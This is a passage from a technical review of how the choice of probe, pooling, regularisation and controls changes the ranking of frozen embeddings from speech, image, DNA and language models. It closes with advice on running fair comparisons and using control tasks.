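Cho and colleagues changed the classifier and the embedding in separate steps, so it is possible to compare the two effects. They used four networks: the members of a karate club, books about politics that people buy together, American college football teams and political blogs. Each node had to be assigned to its group, such as a football league. Hyperbolic embeddings of the networks in two dimensions went into both a hyperbolic and an ordinary SVM. Flat embeddings from DeepWalk, a method that learns from random walks through the network, went into the ordinary SVM only. The scores are AUPR averaged over the groups, from 0 to 1:

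| Classifier | Embedding | Karate | Books | Football | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic SVM | Hyperbolic, 2 dimensions | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary SVM | Hyperbolic, 2 dimensions | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary SVM | DeepWalk, 2 dimensions | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary SVM | DeepWalk, 25 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

On the hyperbolic embeddings, replacing the ordinary SVM with the hyperbolic one gained at most 0.07. Replacing the 2-dimensional DeepWalk embedding with the hyperbolic one gained up to 0.39 with the same classifier. Some of this larger gain may come from a weak baseline. Guessing between the karate club's two similarly sized factions scores about 0.5, so the DeepWalk embeddings of this network seem to have been useless to the SVM at every width.

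The smaller gain may partly reflect tuning. Cho and colleagues tried only three values of $C$ (0.1, 1 and 10). Doorenbos and colleagues later tried 21 values for each SVM on the same hyperbolic embeddings and found hardly any difference between the classifiers. An SVM with horosphere boundaries scored 34.3 on football and an ordinary linear one scored 33.2, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other on the other three networks. Doorenbos and colleagues also used a different metric and a different type of hyperbolic SVM, so tuning may not be the only reason.

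In the same tests, hyperbolic logistic regression had the best score of seven classifiers on the football network (40.2) and the worst on each of the other three networks. It would be hard to predict a hyperbolic classifier's performance on one network from its performance on another.

Cho and colleagues found more consistent gains on simulated data. Their SVM beat the ordinary one on average over 100 datasets made of four hyperbolic clusters, and did at least as well on simulated networks that grow by adding nodes. Its advantage on the networks was larger for labels that applied to fewer nodes. The clusters were hyperbolic by construction, so the results on them show that the classifier works when its assumption is true, but not how often real embeddings meet that assumption.

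### A hyperbolic probe on BERT

A hyperbolic probe can also be used on an embedding that is flat. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, looked for sentence structure in BERT and ELMo. Their probe multiplies each word's embedding by a learned matrix, maps the result into a Poincaré ball of 64 dimensions and applies a second learned matrix there. Training adjusts the matrices until the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The Euclidean probe does the same with flat distances. The table gives the percentage of links that each probe recovered:

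| Embedding | Euclidean probe | Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free layer | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | **82.5** | 85.1 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | **85.9** |

Chen and colleagues found that the Poincaré probe scores higher than the Euclidean one only on contextual embeddings. On ELMo's context-free layer it does slightly worse. They take this as a sign that the Poincaré probe detects structure in the embedding and hasn't just learned to parse sentences. They also varied the probe's curvature. Its scores approached those of the Euclidean probe as the curvature approached zero, and were highest at a curvature of about −1. This control is more convincing than most of the comparisons above because it changes the geometry gradually and leaves the rest of the probe unchanged.

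Which of BERT-large's layers scores higher depends on the probe, and the gap is 0.8 points with either one. When the metric is instead the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones, layer 16 scores slightly higher with both probes.

A similar reversal occurs in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Here the probe learns one point for each class and compares the words' distances to the two points. BERT-base's layer 10 scored higher than layer 9 with the Euclidean probe (83.5% against 81.7%), but layer 9 scored higher with the Poincaré probe (84.9% against 84.2%). The test set has 1,067 sentences, so the gap between layers with the Poincaré probe is only seven or eight sentences. When Chen and colleagues fixed the two class points in advance instead of training them, layer 10 scored higher with the Poincaré probe too, by 0.3 points.

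Making the probe more powerful had a much larger effect than curving its space. Chen and colleagues replaced the first matrix with a GRU, a small recurrent network that reads the whole sentence. They trained these probes on the distances between words and on each word's depth in the tree at the same time, as they did with the simpler probes in this table:

| Probe | ELMo, context-free | ELMo, layer 1 | BERT-base, layer 7 |
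|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 20.1 | 69.8 | **73.8** |
| Poincaré | 19.3 | 73.3 | **78.2** |
| Euclidean with GRU | 68.4 | **87.8** | 79.3 |
| Poincaré with GRU | 74.1 | **87.4** | 86.8 |

Adding the GRU moves ELMo's layer 1 ahead of BERT in both geometries. The context-free embeddings gain about 50 points, so the GRU must be computing much of the sentence structure itself, and the ranking with the GRU is weaker evidence of what is already accessible in the embeddings.

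### Comparisons that changed the embedding

Many other papers report that hyperbolic models beat Euclidean ones, but they retrain the whole network for each geometry. With retraining, even replacing only the last layer changes the embedding, because the earlier layers adapt to the new classifier.

Ganea and colleagues ran such a test before their WordNet experiments. They trained hyperbolic recurrent networks on pairs of sentences, with either hyperbolic or Euclidean logistic regression as the last layer. In one task, the network had to decide whether the second sentence was a corrupted copy of the beginning of the first. With half the words replaced, one type of network reached 76.5% with the Euclidean layer and 62.9% with the hyperbolic one. Across two types of network and four datasets, the Euclidean layer did better in six of eight cases, mostly by small margins. Ganea and colleagues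 suggested that the network may have arranged its embeddings to suit a Euclidean classifier, so they turned to fixed WordNet embeddings.

In *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025) trained Euclidean and hyperbolic convolutional networks on DNA sequences. On 37 of 42 datasets, at least one of two hyperbolic versions had a higher Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) than the Euclidean network. On one task, recognising protein-binding sites in mouse DNA, the MCC rose from 0.37 with the Euclidean network to 0.69 with a hyperbolic one. On another, classifying Covid variants, it fell from 0.66 to 0.37 with the better hyperbolic version.

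Khan and colleagues also combined Euclidean and hyperbolic parts in the same network, and concluded that Euclidean embeddings may still benefit from hyperbolic decision boundaries. This is the closest they come to changing only the probe. But if they trained these mixed networks end to end, as they did the others, the embedding changed along with the boundary, so the gain can't be credited to the boundary alone.

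Several researchers have replied that the Euclidean side of such comparisons was poorly tuned. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated an influential experiment by Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela from 2017. It tests how well distances between embeddings recover the links in WordNet, with no classifier involved. For each link, one ranks the correct noun among unrelated ones by distance, and the score is mean average precision in percent:

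| Dimensions | Euclidean, original paper | Euclidean, repeated | Poincaré, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 85.6 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 91.7 | 89.2 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 92.2 | 89.3 |

In 50 or more dimensions, the Euclidean embeddings are about as good as the Poincaré ones or better. Bansal and Benton suspect that the original experiment kept the Euclidean embeddings inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that only Poincaré embeddings need. When they imposed this limit themselves, the score in 100 dimensions fell from 91.7 to about 12, and increasing the radius to 5 restored it completely. But in 20 or fewer dimensions, the hyperbolic advantage is as large as the original paper reported, and tuning the learning rate did not remove it.

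The same objection has come up for images. In 2023 Gabriel Moreira and colleagues classified images from a handful of labelled examples and got better results from a network with Euclidean distances and embeddings of fixed length than from hyperbolic networks. In 2024 Jason Chou and Nahid Alam trained image-and-caption models in several geometries. Their Euclidean model performed at least as well as CLIP and represented hierarchy at least as well as the hyperbolic model. Like the WordNet experiment, both studies compare trained embeddings, so they can show whether hyperbolic training was worthwhile but not which probe to use for an existing embedding.

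## How often a change of probe has changed the ranking

When researchers have kept the models fixed and changed the probe, the share of model pairs that swapped order has ranged from about 4% to about half, which is the share expected from two unrelated rankings. These studies aren't a random sample of comparisons, so they can't give a general rate, but they help show when a ranking is likely to change.

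Most of them report Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves and there are $n$ models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In a ranking of nine models, swapping two neighbours gives a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the original ranking, while swapping only the first and last gives −0.07. Because the correlation depends so heavily on how far models move, it is useful to count the reversed pairs as well. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

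### Nine speech models, two probes per task

The largest changes in ranking come from speech. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) tested nine frozen models on seven tasks. Eight were the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, with about 95 million and 315 million parameters respectively. The ninth, DistilHuBERT, has 23.5 million. Each model outputs one vector for every 20 milliseconds of speech.

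For each task, the first probe was the standard one from SUPERB, a popular speech benchmark, or close to it. The second was an alternative from the literature on that task:

| Task | First probe | Second probe | Rank correlation | Pairs reversed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | Recurrent network | Conformer | 0.97 | 2 |
| Checking a speaker's identity | X-vector network | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.75 | 8 |
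| Classifying requests to a home assistant | Linear, on the average over time | Recurrent network | 0.67 | 8 |
| Transcribing Welsh | Recurrent network | Small dense network | 0.62 | 9 |
| Transcribing conversation (Buckeye) | Recurrent network | ContextNet | 0.57 | 11 |
| Recognising emotions | Linear, on the average over time | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.22 | 14 |
| Transcribing Basque | Recurrent network | Small dense network | 0.15 | 16 |

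(The paper gives 0.34 for emotions, but that is the ordinary correlation of the scores, not of the ranks.)

On the emotion task, HuBERT Base rose from fourth to first, and wav2vec 2.0 Large fell from third to last. On Basque, wav2vec 2.0 Large fell from first to last, and that drop accounts for half of the reversed pairs. The Basque result matters less in practice, because the second probe got between 56% and 78% of the words wrong, so nobody would choose it.

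On Buckeye, WavLM Large went from fourth to first when ContextNet replaced the recurrent network. When Zaiem and colleagues added a language model, which helps to pick likely word sequences, WavLM Large came first with both probes, and the rank correlation between the probes rose from 0.57 to 0.92. Much of the reordering seems to have involved mistakes that a language model can correct, so it would hardly affect someone who already uses one.

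### Larger probes and smaller models

Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues' *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) argues that small probes favour large models. With the linear probe, all four Large models recognised emotions better than their Base versions. With ECAPA-TDNN, a network that picks out patterns over time, three of the four Base versions did better. HuBERT Large went from 3.8 points ahead of HuBERT Base to 6.7 points behind. On the home assistant requests, the Large models stayed ahead, but their average lead shrank from 14.2 points to 3.3.

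The pattern does not hold for speaker verification, where the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT already beat the Large ones with the first probe.

On a Base model, a linear probe for four emotions has about 3,100 weights, while the ECAPA-TDNN probe has 7.3 million. The larger probe also did better on emotional speech from two other collections without further training, which is evidence against overfitting.

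The larger probe may also have learned the task by itself. As a control, Zaiem and colleagues trained the same probes on plain spectrograms, which record how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. In identifying speakers, ECAPA-TDNN had an error rate of 3.41% on spectrograms, 3.75% on data2vec Base and 3.84% on HuBERT Large. These two models were therefore worse than no pretrained model, which a researcher couldn't tell from the nine models' scores alone. The nine averaged 2.78%, so most of them did help.

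### Did the classifier or the layers cause the reversal?

In these experiments, changing the probe also changed its input, which was a weighted sum of the vectors from all of the model's layers. The weights were learned together with the rest of the probe. On the emotion task, the linear probe relied only on the upper layers, while the ECAPA-TDNN probe spread its weights more widely or favoured the lower layers.

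Zaiem and colleagues separated the two effects for four models by training each probe with the layer weights that the other had learned. The table gives the accuracy on emotions:

| Probe | Layer weights from | data2vec Base | data2vec Large | WavLM Base+ | WavLM Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 63.0 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 75.3 |
| Linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 63.0 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 75.3 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Linear | 62.6 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
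| ECAPA-TDNN | ECAPA-TDNN | 72.1 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 |

They concluded that the choice of layers explains a reasonable part of the larger probe's advantage. The four models are in the same order in the first three rows of the table. Only the last row, which combines the ECAPA-TDNN classifier with ECAPA-TDNN's layer weights, puts data2vec Base above data2vec Large. Starting from the linear probe, changing only the classifier or only the layer weights leaves the order unchanged.

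Measuring the embeddings without a trained probe didn't resolve the disagreement either. Zaiem and colleagues tested how well simple similarity between two recordings' embeddings shows whether the speaker is the same. HuBERT Large came first of nine models on this test but last with ECAPA-TDNN, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.02. In image classification, Quentin Garrido and colleagues proposed a label-free measure in 2022 called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions an embedding effectively uses. It correlated strongly with accuracy on later tasks, but Zaiem and colleagues point out that this accuracy came from linear probes only.

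### Pooling as part of the probe

Image, sound and DNA models usually output many vectors, called *tokens*, for each input, such as one for each patch of a picture. If a classifier needs one vector per input, a *pooling* step must reduce the tokens to one. This step usually averages them or takes a special summary token, often written [CLS], that the model computes alongside the others. The researcher chooses the pooling method after training, though people tend to treat it as part of the model. For DNABERT-2, that choice changed the score about as much as the choice between a forest and a linear probe did.

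*Attentive* probes learn the pooling from the labelled examples. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many of them and proposes a small one called efficient probing. Let the columns of $X$ be the tokens of one image. The probe learns several query vectors $u_j$, and each query assigns a weight to every token:

$$a_j = \operatorname{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad y_j = W_j X a_j$$

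The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so each $y_j$ is a weighted average of the tokens after a learned linear map $W_j$. The probe joins the $y_j$ into one vector and applies a linear classifier to it. If every $u_j$ is zero, all tokens get equal weight and the method reduces to plain averaging followed by a linear map.

Adding a few weights to a probe can raise its accuracy by several points. With MAE, the network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a linear classifier on the average token reached 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding one learned query of 768 numbers raised this to about 72%, and using twelve queries with the linear maps raised it to 75.1%. The tokens evidently already contained the information about the object, and averaging had diluted it.

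The paper gives ImageNet scores for 19 frozen models with nearest neighbours, a linear probe and efficient probing. These are some of them:

| Model | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Efficient probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, base | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| BYOL | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| MAE, large | 58.2 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| DINO, base | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| CAPI, large | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| CLIP, large | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

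MAE overtakes BYOL and CAPI overtakes CLIP when efficient probing replaces the linear probe. The researchers use these cases to challenge the view that models trained to fill in missing patches are weaker. The linear probe did underrate those models, but such reversals are the exception. Of the 171 pairs of models, 7 changed order between the linear probe and efficient probing, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Ten pairs changed order between nearest neighbours and the linear probe.

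Pooling has a larger effect in sound recordings, where a bird call or a slammed door may take up a small part of the clip. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, compared six audio models on 13 datasets and argued that the summary token discards information about short, scattered sounds. One of their tables makes it possible to compare a change of classifier with a change of pooling:

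| Model | Summary token, linear | Summary token, small network | All tokens, linear | All tokens, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | **24.7** | **26.3** | 15.7 | 21.9 |
| Dasheng | 21.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 | **27.5** |
| ASiT | 18.4 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
| EAT | 17.3 | 20.6 | **21.9** | 26.1 |
| SSLAM | 17.0 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| A-MAE | 8.4 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 17.1 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small network on the same summary token reversed 2 of the 15 pairs. Giving the linear probe all the tokens reversed 7, and switching to attention over the tokens reversed 5. BEATs led with either classifier on the summary token but came fourth in both of the other columns. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* reports variation of at most 0.3 for the scores in these four columns, so random variation in fitting can't explain a drop of nine points. In this table, the choice of tokens mattered much more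 than whether the classifier was linear.

### A linear probe against a small network

Visual composition provides a case where the classifier alone seems to reverse a ranking. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether a probe can recognise familiar attributes in new combinations. Their drawings varied in two attributes with 14 values each, which makes 196 combinations. They trained probes on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. The table shows the accuracy with a linear probe and with a network that has two hidden layers of 512 units, for two shares of combinations in the training data:

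| Model | 25%, linear | 25%, network | 93%, linear | 93%, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DINO, large transformer | **0.68** | **0.70** | **0.86** | **0.95** |
| CLIP, large transformer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Switching between the linear probe and the network probe reverses only two of the 24 comparisons that can be made from the paper at four levels of coverage. At 93% coverage, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 beats CLIP with the linear probe but loses to it with the network probe. At 25%, CLIP and the DINO version of ResNet-50 swap ranks. DINO's large transformer ranks first with both probes at every level.

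The reversals are weak evidence. At 93% coverage, only 14 combinations remain for testing, so an unusually hard combination could shift a score by several points. Uselis and colleagues don't give error bars for these scores. They also used the test set to choose the best point in training, which can help a flexible probe more than a simple one.

Changes in the gaps between models are more interesting than changes in their order. At 93%, the two ResNet-50 models are one point apart with the linear probe but ten points apart with the network probe, so someone who saw only the linear scores would call them equal.

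### The stable ranking in GENEB

The most reassuring result comes from *GENEB*, a benchmark of DNA models. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) ranked 40 models on 100 tasks with logistic regression. To check whether the ranking depended on the choice of probe, they repeated the work on 11 of the models and 13 of the tasks using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, keeping everything else the same, including the embeddings and the normalisation.

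The rank correlation between the models' average scores was 0.973. The same five models came top with both probes, though LucaOne moved from third to second. The other two changes were also swaps between neighbours further down, so 3 of 55 pairs reversed. (Ledneva and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.964 over all 143 combinations of model and task. That figure is less relevant, because it would be high even if each task had its own unstable ranking, as long as hard tasks were hard for both probes.)

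Rankings on individual tasks changed more. The median correlation was 0.855, but one promoter task had a correlation of 0.39 and a task about regulatory elements had one of −0.08. Ledneva and colleagues attribute the −0.08 to noise, since the models' scores on that task were very close together. That's likely, but they didn't check whether the ranking also changes between runs of the same probe.

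Changing the regularisation strength had a larger effect than replacing the linear probe with a network. The sweep covered five values of $C$ from 0.01 to 100. With all the training data, the rank correlation between model rankings at two values of $C$ averaged 0.77 and was as low as 0.44. LucaOne's average MCC ranged from 0.415 to 0.614 depending on $C$. Its best score was the highest of any model in the sweep, but only two other models had a lower worst score. GENEB's leader, GENERator-eukaryote-3B, varied only from 0.572 to 0.603. If $C$ were tuned for each model separately, LucaOne might rank above it.

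Ledneva and colleagues found that the ranking barely depended on $C$ when the probe had one training example per class, with correlations of at least 0.98. On two-class tasks, this stability is guaranteed. Penalised logistic regression trained on one example of each class always puts the boundary halfway between the two examples, at right angles to the line that joins them, so changing $C$ changes the probe's confidence but none of its predicted labels. Stability on these tasks is therefore not evidence about the embeddings, although Ledneva and colleagues took the high correlations as a sign that the embeddings' intrinsic quality decides the ranking when data is scarce.

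### Nearest neighbours, linear probes and fine-tuning

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 image models on ImageNet with nearest neighbours and a linear probe. Here too, the two probes ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

That agreement depended on normalising the embeddings first. Normalisation made little difference to some models, such as DINO, but greatly improved the scores of others, especially those trained to fill in missing patches. This makes sense, because a nearest-neighbour probe, unlike a linear one, can't rescale coordinates. If the efficient probing study used unnormalised embeddings, that may explain why nearest neighbours ranked MAE's large version below BYOL while the linear probe ranked it above. Nobody has tested that explanation.

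Fine-tuning agreed least with the other methods. Its average correlation with them on ImageNet was 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe. Fine-tuning changes the embedding, so it measures how good a starting point the model is and need not produce the same ranking.

Earlier work had suggested that models trained by reconstruction do relatively better with fine-tuning because their features are rich but nonlinear. Marks and colleagues instead attribute this to the *backbone*, the network design that the training method is applied to. Most of the reconstruction models were transformers, and many of the others were ResNets. For the two training methods available on both backbones, DINO and MoCo-v3, switching from a ResNet to a transformer raised the fine-tuning score relative to the linear one. This comparison tests their explanation directly, though with only two methods.

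### Why some rankings held and others didn't

Part of the contrast between the speech and DNA studies comes from averaging. GENEB's figure of 0.973 is based on averages over 13 tasks, while the speech correlations are for single tasks. Averaging each speech model's rank over the seven tasks raises the correlation between the two sets of probes to 0.81, from a median of 0.62 for single tasks. WavLM Large has the best average rank with both sets. The stable order of the five DNA models under three probes was also based on an average, over 57 datasets, whereas the RNA embeddings, which three forests ranked differently, were compared on a single classification task. A stable average is useful for choosing a general-purpose model, but it can hide a reversal on an individual task.

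Reversals were also more common between models with similar linear-probe scores. Among the 19 image models, 46 pairs were less than three points apart with the linear probe (leaving out one tie), and 6 of them reversed order with efficient probing. Of the 124 pairs with larger gaps, only MAE and BYOL, which were 6.6 points apart, reversed.

A gap of three points wouldn't have been safe in the emotion task, however. What counts is how the gap compares with the difference in what the two models gain from the new probe. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are a model's scores with the first and second probes, and $g = s_2 - s_1$ is its gain, then

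$$s_2(A) - s_2(B) = \big(s_1(A) - s_1(B)\big) + \big(g(A) - g(B)\big)$$

A new probe moves model B above model A only if B's gain exceeds A's by more than A's original lead, so adding ten points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In GENEB, the models' average scores spanned 0.178 with the linear probe, and their gains spanned only 0.061. In the emotion task, few leads were large enough to rule out a reversal, because the scores spanned 12.3 points and the gains spanned 11.6, from −0.9 for wav2vec 2.0 Large to +10.7 for HuBERT Base.

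This may also explain why LibriSpeech was the exception among the speech tasks. With the first probe, the Large models got 3.1% to 3.7% of the words wrong, the Base models 5.3% to 6.2%, and DistilHuBERT 14%. The second probe changed each score by about one point or less, and the only two reversals were between models of the same size. Zaiem and colleagues suggest instead that the models are biased towards LibriSpeech, because developers use it both for pretraining and as a standard test. Both explanations could be true. Testing theirs would require comparable models developed without LibriSpeech.

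Gains are most uneven when the new probe can use information that the old one did not receive. In GENEB, both probes used the same vector for each sequence. In the emotion task, the second probe had access to the order of the sounds and used other layers, and in the audio study it had access to all the tokens. The audio table directly supports this explanation because it shows the effects of changing the classifier and the pooling separately.

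A model's pretraining probably also affects how much it gains from efficient probing. The gains were largest for models whose training concentrates on individual patches. Models with low linear scores have more room to improve, which could produce the same pattern, but the difference remains between models with similar linear scores. MAE's large version gained 3.3 points from a linear score of 76.0, while DINO gained 0.5 from 77.3. BEiTv2, another model trained on hidden patches, gained 2.7 from 79.0, while iBOT gained 0.5 from 78.7. The models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

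Varied architectures seem neither necessary nor sufficient for rankings to change. The nine speech models are similar transformers with different training, and their rankings changed the most. GENEB's subset includes several kinds of network with between 50 million and 4 billion parameters, and its average ranking hardly changed, although HyenaDNA, the only model in it that isn't a transformer, gained the most from the nonlinear probe.

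Architecture can shape an embedding before any training. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, applied linear and nonlinear probes to embeddings of particle tracks from two detectors. They found that one of their two network designs was highly informative on several tasks even with random weights, and that the two designs organised their embeddings differently. A change of probe could therefore raise one architecture's score more than another's even if both had learned the same amount in training. This is a conjecture for most of the rankings above, because only a few of those studies probed untrained copies of their models.

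## Running a comparison that the probe does not decide

A researcher comparing two embeddings can choose the probe before seeing any scores. If they try several probes first, they will often find one that gives the ranking they hoped for. Suppose embeddings A and B are equally good and the researcher tries four probes whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one puts A ahead is 15 in 16. Real probes share many errors, so the true chance is lower, but still above the 50% for a single probe chosen in advance.

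A sound comparison follows these steps:

1. Write down the claim, the metric and the main probe.
2. Fix the data splits, the layer and the pooling.
3. Choose two or three further probes with different invariances.
4. Tune every pair of embedding and probe with the same budget, on validation data.
5. Repeat the fits over several random seeds.
6. Run the controls.
7. Report every score, including those from fits that failed.

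The claim should also state the number of labels the probe gets, since changing that alone reversed the ranking of SwAV and MSN. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) is a good example of the first step because it explains what each of its probes tests. Nearest neighbours test whether examples of the same class lie close together, a probe with five labels per class tests how well a few examples describe each class, and a linear probe tests whether the classes are linearly separable. A fixed seed also gives every model the same few labelled examples.

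Changing only the data split can reverse a ranking. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step. On a random split, simple chemical descriptors predicted a molecule's drug-likeness better than the embedding did, by 0.026 in $R^2$. When molecules with the same core structure were kept on the same side of the split, the embedding led by 0.019. Its score hardly changed, but the descriptors' score fell from 0.612 to 0.568, apparently because their predictions had depended on core structures seen in training.

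Using the last layer of both models can also favor one of them. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, found that deeper layers of pretrained networks did better on ordinary photographs, but that scores stayed flat or fell with depth when the networks were used to match related genes from cell images. A researcher who wants the best layer of each model can choose it on validation data, trying the same number of layers for each. Svatko and colleagues tried four per network.

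A forest and a nearest-neighbour vote complement a linear probe well, and any difference in their results suggests a follow-up test. If the forest's result differs, the researcher can refit it after randomly rotating the embeddings. If the nearest-neighbour result differs, the researcher can whiten the embeddings to check whether unequal variances are responsible. In *METAPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2023) trained 1,010 classifiers for each pair of dataset and embedding, because a single classifier's score may not characterise an embedding. But all of them were linear classifiers or small neural networks, so even an average over them can reflect a narrow choice of classifier family.

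The tuning budget must be the same for A and B under each probe, but it can differ between the forest and the linear probe. With two embeddings, four probes, ten tasks, five seeds and 20 settings, the grid needs 8,000 fits, which is usually practical with frozen embeddings. In a larger benchmark, the researcher can run the main probe on every task and the others on a subset chosen in advance. For their subset, Ledneva and colleagues took one task from each of 13 functional categories.

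### Picking the best probe on test data

Scoring each embedding by its best probe favors the embedding tested with more probes, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of scores. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 80% on both embeddings, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of four scores will average 81.0%, and the best of twenty will average 81.9%. A researcher who tries twenty probes on A and four on B will therefore score A almost a point higher on average, even though the true accuracies are equal.

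Trying the same number of probes on both embeddings doesn't make the comparison fully fair, because picking the best score helps the embedding with noisier scores more. Choosing each embedding's probe on validation data and then scoring only that probe on the test set fixes this. The result shows which embedding is better for someone free to choose the classifier, but not which is more linearly separable.

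### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied how much of a probe's score comes from its own ability to memorise. Their main example was tagging words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so that "run" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can still do well on test sentences because most of their words also occur in training.

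*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. The network therefore used most of its extra flexibility to memorise. Dropout, a popular way to limit such probes, did not help, but a much smaller hidden layer did.

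Selectivity is a better guide for choosing a probe than for ranking embeddings. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. That may be true, but the second layer's selectivity is higher only because random tags are harder to learn from it. An embedding that also makes words easy to identify is no worse for labeling parts of speech.

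The ranking by selectivity can also depend on the probe. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, the first layer was slightly more selective than the second with a probe that scores pairs of words using one matrix (6.7 against 6.2). The second layer was more selective than the first when the probe had a hidden layer (1.4 against −1.0).

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal learner just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels are absent from the embedding. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in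 the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An embedding that identifies each word contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag, so control accuracy depends on the embedding as well as the probe.

Many recent papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among the training examples. A sound probe should then score at chance on new examples, as it did for A S and colleagues (AUROC between 0.49 and 0.52). If it doesn't, test information has probably leaked into training or the scoring is wrong. But this control can't measure memorisation, because memorised labels don't help on new examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the control as random labels and takes high selectivity as a sign that the embedding encodes the property. That inference is too strong with shuffled labels, because every probe that scores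 well on the real labels would show high selectivity.

Shuffling labels is more informative if it preserves a shortcut the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had detected more than position.

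*Refit the Probe* (2026) ran a similar control that swapped the labels of whole sequences, using ten shuffles and three model seeds. On one two-label task, all the control averages fell between 49.8% and 50.2%. Repeating the shuffle matters because the result of a single shuffle can be above or below chance by luck.

Researchers can also turn shuffling into a significance test by refitting the probe on many shuffled copies and counting how often the score matches or beats the real one. Hackett and colleagues did this 1,000 times for their emerald photographs. MAE with boosted trees had a p-value of 0.023, which is evidence that it beats chance but not that it beats the supervised network. SigLIP2 had a p-value of 0.021. The random numbers had no p-value, but they scored almost as high as SigLIP2, so they might well have looked significant too.

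### An untrained copy of each model

Comparing a model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights, shows how much of a probe's score comes from training. A S and colleagues made this comparison for SynFlowNet on eleven chemical properties. The trained network's score was never more than 0.036 higher than the untrained copy's. For drug-likeness, the trained network's $R^2$ was 0.586 and the untrained copy's was 0.581. The shuffled-label controls scored at chance throughout, so they did not reveal how little training had added to the probe's scores.

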